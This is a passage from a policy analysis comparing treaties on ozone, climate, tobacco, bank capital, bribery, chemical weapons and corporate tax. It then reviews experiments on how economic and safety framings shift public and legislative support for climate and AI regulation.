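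In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or exempt developing countries from new commitments in the same period. The Montreal Protocol would have failed the second condition, because it gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. The same month, Janet Yellen, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, told Congress that no economic model could give a definitive estimate of the cost of limiting emissions. Negotiators completed the Kyoto text five months after the vote, and Nordhaus and Boyer did not publish the estimates in the table until 2000.

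The calculation therefore cannot have caused the vote, but an economic argument may have. The resolution itself listed job losses, higher energy costs and trade disadvantages as risks. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough idea of the costs and benefits, not that they used precise figures. That is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because historians can attribute a rough idea to almost anyone who votes as the theory predicts. He acknowledges that interest groups also influenced the American debate.

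Economists who had worked for Clinton disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol. *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto*, by a former senior economist at the Council of Economic Advisers, compares the treaty to turning a battleship with a third of the crew on board, because the countries that would soon be the largest emitters might never take part. Frankel (2002), a former member of the Council, defends the treaty in *You’re Getting Warmer* as part of the most feasible path.

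Other critics reject Sunstein's method. Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, which results from a much broader range of activities than ozone loss. If he is right, the table describes how some influential people saw Kyoto but is a poor guide to whether they should have accepted the treaty.

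The expected winners included Russia and Eastern Europe, where emissions had fallen with the economic collapse after communism. Nordhaus and Boyer projected that selling spare permits would earn them $112 billion. American companies and consumers would have paid most of the cost. Orszag and Dinan (2008), then at the Congressional Budget Office, note that a worldwide tax or permit system would lower the total cost but be much less likely to change the distribution of benefits. A country that expects little damage from climate change could still lose from a treaty that benefits the world, unless other countries paid it to join.

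The Kyoto Protocol did not restrict trade with non-members, and Canada withdrew without penalty after missing its target. All 36 countries that fully participated still met their targets for 2008–2012, although Sunstein had predicted that most EU countries would fail to comply. Nine of the 36 did so by acquiring emission credits from abroad, and the 2008 financial crisis made compliance easier by reducing emissions.

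### Jobs, exports and the Kigali Amendment

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to phase most of them out. Rich countries must cut HFC use by 85% by 2036. Poorer countries have about ten years longer and continue to receive money from the ozone fund.

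American companies such as Honeywell and Chemours, which DuPont had created from its chemicals business, had already invested in replacements. In 2018 two trade associations published a study they had commissioned from economic consultants and University of Maryland researchers. It estimated that ratifying the amendment would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027 and raise exports by $5 billion a year, because American firms would gain a larger share of the world market for cooling equipment.

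These figures do not measure the gain to the whole economy. Some of the 33,000 workers would have had other jobs, and a larger American share of world sales means a smaller share for foreign firms. The industry also had a stake in the result. Conservative opponents of the treaty argued that owners of air conditioners and refrigerators would pay more for coolant and repairs.

The study came too late to influence the negotiators in Kigali, but its supporters used it in Congress. In June 2018 thirteen Republican senators urged President Trump to submit the amendment for ratification and warned that American manufacturers could otherwise lose their advantage to China. Senators Tom Carper, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, later cited the study's wider estimate of 150,000 direct and indirect jobs to promote a domestic law to phase down HFCs. Trump never submitted the amendment, but in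 December 2020 he signed that law as part of a large spending package.

The Senate ratified the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. By then domestic law already required American companies to make roughly the same cuts, so ratification added little to their costs. Refusing to ratify would have threatened their exports, because from 2033 members may not trade HFCs with countries outside the agreement. Senators had also voted unanimously to press for an end to China's treatment as a developing country under the Protocol.

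The jobs argument came after the international agreement but before both of Congress's decisions. It may have persuaded some Republicans, or given them a respectable reason to support companies in their states. The EPA published its cost-benefit analysis in 2021, after Congress had passed the domestic law, so the analysis could not have influenced that law. The agency estimated net benefits of more than $270 billion by 2050, mostly from avoided climate damage, which the industry's campaign had hardly mentioned.

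### Tobacco taxes and finance ministries

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, covers advertising, health warnings, smoking in public places and taxes. It deals mostly with harm within each country. A government that reduces smoking at home saves its own citizens' lives even if its neighbours do nothing, so the treaty did not need trade restrictions to be worth joining. It also did not create a large fund like the one for ozone.

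Finance ministries had often resisted tobacco controls because they feared losing jobs and revenue. In *Curbing the Epidemic* (1999), the World Bank responded that former smokers would spend their money on other goods, which would create jobs elsewhere, although countries that depended heavily on growing tobacco could lose. On revenue, it estimated that a 10% price rise would cut cigarette sales by only about 4% in rich countries and 8% in poorer ones.

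Revenue rises because sales fall by a smaller percentage than the tax goes up. Suppose a pack costs $5, including $3 of tax, and people buy 100 million packs a year. The government collects $300 million. If it adds 50 cents of tax, the price rises by 10%. Using the Bank's estimate for rich countries, sales fall to 96 million packs and revenue rises to $336 million. Using its estimate for poorer countries, sales fall to 92 million and revenue still rises, to $322 million. The tax both raises money and reduces harm because many smokers keep buying cigarettes while others quit.

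The World Bank published its report three years after the World Health Assembly first called for a convention and about a year before formal negotiations began. The report therefore cannot be why health ministries wanted a treaty, but it may have reassured other ministries during the negotiations. It did not persuade governments to accept a binding tax rate. Article 6 of the convention recognises tax as an effective way to reduce smoking but preserves each country's right to set its own tax policy.

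Governments' later choices suggest that the revenue argument had limited influence. By 2022, only about 40 countries taxed cigarettes at the WHO's recommended level of at least 75% of the retail price, while about 100 required large picture warnings on packs, which raise no money. If finance ministries had acted mainly to raise revenue, high taxes should have spread at least as quickly as warnings.

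The clearest example of a finance ministry that did act is in the Philippines, where the finance department led a campaign for higher tobacco and alcohol taxes. The government promised to spend most of the extra revenue on health care. The Senate approved the final bill in 2012 by a single vote, despite strong opposition from the tobacco industry. Tobacco tax revenue more than doubled the following year, and smoking fell. But the country had joined the convention in 2005, so for seven years membership and the World Bank's argument had not been enough to bring about the tax increase.

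Other finance ministries had used the argument before the World Bank made it. British governments raised tobacco taxes faster than inflation every year from 1993, then dropped the automatic increases around 2000 as smuggling grew. Canada cut its cigarette taxes in 1994 to fight smuggling, and its revenue fell while the number of young smokers rose. Members of the convention later negotiated a separate agreement against the illicit trade, the part of the problem that no country can solve alone.

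Dependence on tobacco revenue can also make a government cautious. China's state tobacco company provides a substantial share of public revenue. When the government raised cigarette taxes in 2009, the company absorbed the increase and shop prices hardly changed. Another increase in 2015 did raise shop prices, and sales fell by about 3% while revenue rose, as the World Bank would have predicted. The extra revenue came from people who kept smoking, and the poorest of them paid the largest share of their income.

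## Negotiations on banking, bribery, tax and chemical weapons

A government that tightens the rules for its own companies may lose business to countries with looser ones. Opponents of AI safety requirements often predict this. Governments have faced the same problem in banking, foreign bribery, chemicals and corporate tax, and reached an agreement in each case, though the United States later obtained an exemption from part of the tax agreement.

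### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, who lose their money first if loans go bad. Holding more capital makes a bank safer, but capital costs more than deposits. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 15% a year and depositors 7%. A bank that must hold $8 million of capital against a $100 million loan pays $400,000 a year more for its funding than a competitor holding $3 million. To make the same profit, it has to charge the borrower 0.4 percentage points more in interest.

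The 1988 Basel Accord, which set an international minimum for bank capital, grew out of the Latin American debt crisis. The nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. If those countries had repaid less than about 29 cents on the dollar, the banks would have lost all their capital. The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund to lend the debtors enough to keep up their payments, which required $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress approved the money in 1983 but demanded higher capital requirements for banks in return.

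American bankers replied that Japanese competitors already had looser rules and that a stricter American capital requirement would widen the gap. Congress responded by linking higher requirements at home to an international agreement. Talks among bank supervisors in Basel, Switzerland, moved slowly until January 1987, when American and British regulators announced a joint standard. They also suggested that foreign banks might have to meet it to operate in New York or London. Japan's banks needed both markets, and by December a group of rich countries including Japan had settled on a minimum capital requirement of 8%. Japan won a concession letting banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital.

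The political scientist Ethan Kapstein attributed the accord to a shared need for stability. In his account, regulators wanted safer banks but feared that acting alone would drive business abroad. They were able to act together because they shared an understanding of the danger and had American and British leadership. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, instead attribute the American proposal to domestic politics. They argue that politicians wanted to tighten the rules without harming American banks, and so sought an agreement that would shift part of the cost to foreign competitors.

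The threat to foreign banks favours this second explanation, because governments that all expected to gain from a common standard would not have needed threatening. Oatley and Nabors find that agreement came only after the United States used its financial power to rule out the status quo. But Japanese banks may not have lost much. In 1996 the economist John Wagster reported that their shareholders had gained about a third from the events leading up to the accord, and concluded that the accord had not removed the banks' advantage. Wagster's result is better evidence of the accord's effect than of American motives, because an attempt to shift costs can fail.

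More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, although Quillin notes that it had no enforcement mechanism and that nobody campaigned systematically to spread it. Most of those countries had no banks that threatened American ones, so the quarrel with Japan cannot explain their decision. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) gives more weight to market pressure. A bank with little capital looks risky to its lenders, so other countries have a reason to copy a standard once the main financial centres have adopted it.

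The complaint about Japanese competition helped get the standard adopted, but a standard that binds every competitor can still be badly designed. Oatley points out that the accord required banks to hold the same capital against a loan to a company with the best credit rating as against a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. Banks could charge the start-up more interest, so they had a reason to prefer the riskier loan. They also moved safe loans off their books and kept the risky ones. The Federal Reserve estimated that the securities involved were equivalent to more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks.

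The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* goes further and claims broad agreement that the accord's risk categories made the financial system less stable. This effect is hard to establish because nobody knows how banks would have behaved without the accord. A working group of the Basel supervisors reported in 1999 that average capital at large banks in the main member countries had risen from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. These ratios use the same flawed risk categories, so they may overstate the improvement.

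Correcting the flaws was slow because every change helped some countries' banks and hurt others'. Germany delayed the publication of proposed revisions because it wanted to protect an advantage its banks had, and European governments resisted a method that American banks were better prepared to use. Oatley would prefer that governments agree on broad principles and write their own national rules, which each could update quickly and the others would review.

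### Foreign bribery

In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Investigations after the Watergate scandal had led hundreds of companies to admit questionable payments, and Congress acted mainly out of moral outrage and concern for the country's reputation. No other major exporting country had such a law, and French and German companies could deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

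American companies spent the next decade lobbying to weaken the law. Congress relaxed parts of it in 1988 and asked the president to seek an agreement in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. By the mid-1990s business groups had begun to support an international rule, because Congress was unlikely to repeal the domestic one.

The economic premise had some support. In 1995 the economist James Hines found that American business activity in countries where bribery was common fell after 1977. *International Bribery* (Spahn 2015) cites estimates that American companies lost contracts worth between $45 billion and $80 billion to mostly European competitors that paid bribes. These totals exaggerate the loss to the United States because they include the full price of each contract instead of the profit, and the American bidder might have lost some of the contracts anyway.

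American companies wanted a treaty because they were losing contracts to competitors that paid bribes, but European governments had an economic reason to refuse because their own companies won business that way. Abbott and Snidal (2002) therefore argue in *Values and Interests* that economic interests alone cannot explain the agreement. They model how participants motivated by values interact with participants motivated by interests, who use different strategies. American exporters supplied much of the political pressure in Washington. Campaigners such as Transparency International, founded in 1993, made bribery a moral issue, and European ministers found the practice hard to defend in public while corruption scandals were bringing down politicians at home.

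The timing supports this explanation. American companies had faced the same disadvantage since 1977, and an American attempt to negotiate a UN treaty had collapsed by the end of that decade. By 1997, public attitudes to corruption had changed, and the Clinton administration had made the subject a higher diplomatic priority than its predecessors had. Competition had not changed enough to explain why European governments gave way.

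OECD members and five other countries adopted the Anti-Bribery Convention in November 1997. The text (reprinted in Pieth 2014, *The OECD Convention on Bribery*) calls equivalence among the members' measures "an essential object and purpose" and provides for monitoring, in which officials from other member countries examine each country's laws and prosecutions and publish their findings. Congress brought American law into line the following year and named its statute the International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act.

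The treaty also changed how the United States enforced its own law. Brewster (2017) argues that it gave American prosecutors the legitimacy to pursue foreign companies as well as domestic ones, so they could impose large penalties without putting American companies at a disadvantage. Seven of the ten highest penalties up to that time were against foreign companies. In a separate article, Brewster describes how the United States used the size of its market to press other countries to follow the rules. A foreign company that sells shares in New York, for example, may have to answer to American prosecutors even if its own government does nothing.

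Lady (2022) doubts that such pressure can last, and argues that the American campaign is bound to fail because governments will protect their national interests in the most important cases. Later American policy gives this view some support. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the 1977 law for 180 days, saying that it harmed American competitiveness. Under guidelines issued that June, prosecutors must consider whether a bribe deprived an American company of a fair chance to compete. The administration thus justified narrower enforcement with the same argument about lost contracts that had earlier helped to spread the rule abroad.

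### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also applies to ordinary businesses, because many ingredients of these weapons have peaceful uses. Companies that handle listed chemicals have to report on them and may have to admit inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002) lists the loss of trade secrets as an issue for American industry. The United States gave up little militarily, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most of its stockpile in 1985.

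The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported the treaty despite the new regulation. One of its leaders said that senators acted surprised to hear this from the chemical industry (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*). Its president, Fred Webber, told the Senate that the industry had at first shared many of the critics' worries. It then helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping and tested them repeatedly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. Companies could support the treaty partly because they had made its inspections less burdensome.

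Chemical companies also expected to lose sales if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members had to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members, to put pressure on hostile states. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC* reports the industry's estimate that these restrictions would put $600 million of its annual sales at risk, about 1% of its $60 billion in exports. That mattered to the companies concerned but was hardly a reason for the whole country to accept or reject an arms treaty. The estimate also came from an association with an interest in the outcome, and nobody could check it unless the Senate refused to ratify.

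Opponents also made economic arguments. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called the treaty a burden to business and suggested that the association might support it in the hope of selling more chemicals to countries such as Iran. It accepted, however, that exporters would face stricter limits if the United States did not ratify. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) hearing on April 15, the owner of a small manufacturing company testified alongside Webber, and smaller businesses complained about the paperwork. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, the main federation of small businesses denied opposing the treaty and said it no longer expected its members to be affected.

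The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Industry support alone had not been enough in September 1996, when the Clinton administration withdrew the treaty from a planned vote because it expected to lose. At that time senators could also read a letter, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1996), in which former President George H. W. Bush wrote that the treaty would not place "an unnecessary burden on legitimate activities".

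In October 1996 Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, so the treaty would take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States, and the export restrictions were no longer a remote possibility. By April, President Clinton had also accepted a long list of conditions from Republican senators. Bob Dole, his Republican opponent in the 1996 election, dropped his objections the day before the vote. The deadline probably made the industry's argument more effective, but it equally strengthened the argument that the United States should not be outside the treaty with Libya and North Korea.

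In July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying all the chemical weapons they had declared. The treaty's inspections have worked less well against a government determined to cheat. Syria joined in 2013, handed over a stockpile, and then used chemical weapons again. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

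### The global minimum tax

Countries that compete for investment by cutting corporate tax can all end up with less revenue. In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. The rules make it unprofitable for a country to stay below the minimum. For example, if a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, it pays €10 million less than the minimum, ignoring an allowance for staff and equipment. That country can collect the €10 million itself. If it doesn't, it loses the revenue without saving the company anything, because the parent company's home country can collect the money or, failing that, other countries where the company operates can.

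The OECD, which oversaw the negotiations, promoted the global minimum tax partly with estimates of how much it would raise. Michel (2026) compares several of these estimates in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*.

| Published | What the OECD estimated | Share of worldwide corporate tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Yearly gain from a broader reform | About 4% |
| 2023 | Yearly gain from the minimum tax | 9% |
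| 2024 | Yearly gain from the minimum tax | 6.5% to 8.1% |
| July 2026 | Revenue actually raised in 2024 | 2.4% to 3.4% |
| July 2026 | Future yearly gain, allowing for the US exemption | 3.2% to 5.4% |

The largest estimates came too late to explain the agreement. The EU adopted its directive in December 2022, a month before the OECD estimated the gain at $220 billion a year, a figure Bunn criticises in *What the OECD's Pillar Two Impact Assessment Misses*. OECD (2024) lowered the estimate to between $155 billion and $192 billion. By then, according to Accounting Today's *Global firms face radical tax changes if minimum levy bites*, the estimates were meant to show reluctant governments what they would lose by not carrying out the agreement. They may have influenced how quickly countries passed laws, but governments had already signed up on the basis of smaller figures.

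Michel says the tax raised only about a third of what the OECD had projected in 2023, which is true of the shares in the table. In dollars, the first-year revenue of $90 billion to $124 billion was 41% to 56% of the $220 billion forecast. The dollar figures are closer to the forecast because total corporate tax revenue had grown. Michel blames the shortfall on old data, the assumption that nearly every country would take part, and exemptions that any political compromise would have required. Leigh Thomas of Reuters notes that the earlier projections described what the reform might eventually raise, while the new estimate covers only its first year.

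Evidence on investment is also preliminary. OECD (2026) found that companies subject to the tax paid higher rates than other companies, with no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment in 2024. Michel objects that investment takes longer to respond. He calculates from other research that the increase in tax rates would eventually reduce investment by about 8%.

Hungary's case shows that revenue made the minimum tax attractive but does not fully explain why countries accepted it. Hungary, which had a corporate tax rate of 9%, blocked the EU's minimum tax directive in June 2022. Three weeks later the United States gave notice that it would end its tax treaty with Hungary, and Hungary dropped its veto that December. Világgazdaság's *Félpénz jött be az adóból* (2026) reports that the motive for ending the treaty is disputed, because Americans had criticised the treaty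 since at least 2010. Hungary was also negotiating with the EU over billions of euros in frozen funds when it dropped the veto. Its finance ministry expected the minimum tax to raise 96.4 billion forints a year, but it raised 52.4 billion.

Ireland agreed only in 2021, after negotiators removed wording that could have allowed a rate above 15%. It had feared that the wider reform would reduce its revenue. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) now reports an expected gain of €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. Israel's treasury has made the revenue argument most directly. Globes' *האוצר מנסה לקדם מס חברות מינימלי. מה זה אומר?* reports that it told legislators that tax not paid in Israel would be paid elsewhere. A law took effect there in January 2026, but by November the parliament had not approved the detailed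 regulations.

The United States had the power to refuse the minimum tax agreement. Trump withdrew American support on his first day back in office in January 2025, objecting to other countries taxing the profits of American companies. That May, Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors and companies from countries that did so. The G7 group of rich countries gave way in June. Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Minimum Tax Pact Shows Vow to Curb Profit Shifting, OECD Says* (2025) describes the bargain, in which two of the three main enforcement rules would not apply to American companies and the administration would ask Congress to drop the retaliatory tax.

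A wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions approved this exemption in January 2026. So far only the United States qualifies, as Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* explains. American companies must still pay when the country where they earn a profit tops up its own tax to 15%, so Ireland can keep collecting from them. But if a low-tax country chooses not to top up its tax, no other country can use the minimum tax to collect the difference from an American company. The exemption rests on the claim that the United States' own, different minimum tax on foreign profits is strict enough.

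By late 2026 the tax had survived in a weaker form. Counts of the countries applying it range from about 55 to 65, depending on whether they include those still preparing to. In September the OECD published a method for countries to review one another's laws, replacing self-assessments, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026). One expert quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* says that the January agreement both waters down the tax and preserves it. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* says foreign companies might move their headquarters to the United States to gain the exemption. If many did, the agreement would have created a new form of the tax competition that Pillar Two was meant to end.

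### What the eight agreements have in common

The table adds the four agreements on ozone, climate and tobacco. The gains, industry positions and earlier rules are those of the United States.

| Agreement | Expected domestic gain | Industry position | Earlier domestic rule | Penalty for staying out | Side payments | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (1987) | Very large, mainly fewer deaths | Supported a common limit | Aerosol ban, 1978 | Trade restrictions | Fund for poorer countries | National reports | Every country joined |
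| Kyoto (1997) | Small | Mostly opposed | No national limit | None | Sale of spare permits | Reviewed emissions reports | US never ratified |
| Kigali (2016) | Exports, jobs, less climate damage | Supported | Phase-down law, 2020 | Trade ban from 2033 | Ozone fund | National reports | US ratified in 2022 |
| Tobacco (2003) | Fewer deaths, more revenue | Opposed | Taxes and warnings | None | Little aid | National reports | Over 180 members; US never ratified |
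| Basel (1988) | Safer banks, fairer competition | Wanted foreign rivals bound | Capital law, 1983 | Threat to market access | Concession on share gains | National supervisors | Over 100 countries adopted it |
| Bribery (1997) | Fairer competition for contracts | Supported | Bribery law, 1977 | Possible US prosecution | None | Review by other members | Over 40 members; uneven enforcement |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Security, protected exports | Large firms supported | Stockpile law, 1985 | Trade restrictions | Help with Russian destruction | Inspections | Declared stockpiles destroyed |
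| Minimum tax (2021) | Revenue, though American firms might pay it abroad | Divided | Tax on foreign profits, 2017 | Other countries collect the tax | Exemption for US firms | Review by other members | About 60 countries; US withdrew |

In most of these cases, the United States had a domestic rule before it joined an agreement, which gave its companies a reason to want their competitors to face the same rule. Most agreements also penalized countries for staying out. The penalties worked best against countries that needed something the members controlled, as Japan did for its banks in 1987. They worked poorly against the United States in the tax negotiations, because it could threaten the members with greater harm.

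Governments agreed to the bribery convention without side payments, although these mattered in the ozone negotiations. They did not need strict verification to reach agreement either. Only the chemical weapons treaty provides for international inspections of factories, and most of the others rely on what governments report about themselves.

Industry's position is the factor that most closely matches American participation. The affected companies preferred a common rule in all five cases where the United States joined and stayed in, and were opposed or divided in the three where it refused or withdrew. If industry support made no difference, the chance of a match this exact would be 1 in 56.

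That calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Whoever classifies an industry's position already knows how the negotiation ended, and "supported" covers both DuPont's cautious acceptance of a limit and the chemical industry's campaign for ratification. With half a dozen conditions to compare, one may well match the outcomes by chance. The cases are also related, since the Kigali Amendment changed the Montreal Protocol. Companies may support a treaty because governments have already adapted it to suit them, in which case their support is partly a result of the negotiations.

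The pattern changes if success is measured differently. The tobacco convention was very successful at attracting members, despite the industry's opposition and without any penalty for non-members. Basel and the bribery convention appear to have reduced harm less than their membership suggests.

All eight negotiations in the table produced at least a text, so the table leaves out those that failed earlier. One of these was the attempt at a United Nations treaty on bribery in the late 1970s. The United States already had its own law against foreign bribery and asked other countries to adopt the same rule, but they refused.

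## Experiments and surveys on how arguments persuade

Each international negotiation happened only once, so nobody can know whether a government would have acted on a different argument. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to groups and showing each group a different argument for the same policy. If the groups are large, a clear difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the arguments. But most participants are members of the public, not politicians.

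### Side benefits of climate policy

Researchers have tested economic frames longest on climate policy. The idea is that people unmoved by climate warnings might support the same policy for the sake of jobs or new technology. McCright and colleagues (2016) quote one optimist who wrote that reframing could "generate the level of public engagement required for policy action".

Bain and colleagues (2016) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries for *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*. Respondents who thought that tackling climate change would bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act on it. This was true whether or not they considered climate change important, and differences in political ideology, age or gender did not explain it.

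*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with 1,664 Americans that tested whether changing the justification for climate policy would increase support for it. Participants read a text that gave one benefit of climate policy: lower climate risk, innovation and green jobs, stronger communities, or better health. They were then asked about their support for government policy and their willingness to act personally. No alternative did consistently better than climate risk, and the average differences were very small and not statistically significant. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the larger estimates were negative, but these were not significant either.

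The two studies could both be right because they measured different things. Bain and colleagues measured beliefs that people already held. Someone who favours climate action may expect it to create jobs partly because they favour it. Even if the belief does motivate people, a short text may not be enough to instil it in, for example, a voter who thinks wind farms destroy jobs.

This does not explain the whole disagreement. In 2012 Bain and other researchers reported a randomised experiment in which hearing about side benefits did make Australian climate sceptics more willing to act, and Bernauer and McGrath reused much of its wording. Bernauer and McGrath suggest that most people have already heard many competing claims about climate policy, so one more makes little difference. They also suspect that studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which would make framing look more powerful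 than it is.

Later research has mostly found small effects. In a 2024 study, a team led by Madalina Vlasceanu and Kimberly Doell tested, on 59,440 people in 63 countries, 11 ways to encourage climate action. The best method for increasing policy support, writing a letter to a member of a future generation, raised it by 2.6%. The type of economic argument may matter too. In 2015 Alexander Severson and Eric Coleman reported that an appeal to economic fairness raised overall support for climate policy, but an appeal to economic efficiency did not.

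### Emails to state legislators

One of the few experiments on politicians concerns AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and others only described the think tank. Some also framed AI as an issue of technological competition, and others as an issue of ethics. The researchers counted how many recipients clicked on links, signed up for a webinar on AI or attended it.

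Emails with expert information increased engagement by 28%, and emails with stories by 34%, compared with a plain description. If 100 out of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The economic frame did no better or worse than the ethical one, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this was true regardless of party.

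A click shows interest rather than support, since a legislator might attend a webinar to oppose regulation more effectively. A staff member, rather than the legislator, may also have opened the email. The frames are also only loosely related to safety requirements. Two of the stories, for example, did not concern a catastrophe. The economic one was about competition between the United States and China, which opponents of regulation also emphasise, and the ethical one was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

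*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports that stories can also undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. An advocate who judged an email campaign only by its click rate could miss this effect.

### Economic stories about AI

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested economic arguments on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read one of three statements attributed to a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the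 two.

The table shows how each group differed from the control group, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene from 64% in the control group to about 71%. But "intervene" could mean anything from taxing robots to subsidising AI. When the researchers asked about particular policies, support for stronger regulation and for breaking up large technology companies rose slightly, by a similar amount after each of the three statements, including the optimistic one.

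The statements also did not make people more willing to campaign. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions on automation and AI, but only around 3% did. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effect on policy preferences had disappeared. The US election and the fall of the German government happened in between, but a single statement would compete with other news in any year.

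In three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants still worried more about the immediate harms. Advocates of economic frames sometimes assume that talk of catastrophe sounds far-fetched or distracts people from more familiar problems. The experiments tested the second assumption.

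### Safety or innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. This gap of 12 percentage points was roughly four times the size of the gaps for the other two features.

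The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, more modest in India, and too small to be statistically significant in China. Left-right ideology made no difference, but people with a good education, a high income and a professional or managerial job preferred safety less strongly than others. Most ministers and senior officials belong to this group, so a safety argument may appeal to them less than surveys of the general public suggest.

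Lundgren and Tallberg varied the aim of the policy, whereas a frame changes only the reason given for the policy. A law could put safety first and still win votes because its sponsor talks about jobs. But the results give advocates little reason to think the public needs to hear about innovation before it will accept a safety rule.

Few studies directly compare safety, economic, national-security and child-protection frames. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026. The consultancy recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discussing the breach of Hugging Face, and ending with warnings of catastrophe. It says this order works with men and women on both the left and the right. But the focus groups were not a randomised test, so they cannot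 show whether talking about jobs and children made the later warnings more persuasive. The recommended message also covers economic harms AI might cause, but not the economic benefits of regulating it.

In *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* (2025), a trial registered at George Washington University, participants read about one of six subjects, including job losses, job opportunities, privacy and geopolitics, or join a control group. None of the six subjects is catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, but none of the texts made an economic case for safety rules.

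### Unfamiliar risks

Bernauer and McGrath thought that framing might still work on people who know little about an issue. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this in two American experiments, one on science funding with 1,007 people and one on satellite cybersecurity with 894. Some participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about how a problem would affect their own lives, such as having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. Other participants read a story by an expert or wrote about something unrelated.

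Writing a personal story raised support for satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 70th percentile of support. For science funding, the effect was 0.16 standard deviations overall, but 0.32 among people who said they knew little about the topic and close to zero among the others. People less familiar with satellite cybersecurity also responded more than the others in that experiment, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance when the personal story was compared with the expert's.

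The personal stories made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, so making a risk feel closer does not guarantee much more support for action on it. Neither story was an economic argument in the usual sense. If unfamiliarity makes people persuadable, advocates may have less influence over opinions about AI now than they had in 2021 or 2024, because many more people have since heard arguments on both sides.

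### What experts thought was feasible

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 US-based experts to rate 11 types of measure in January and February 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate the same options over several rounds and can reconsider after learning what the others think. The experts rated most measures as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more doubtful about feasibility as the rounds went on.

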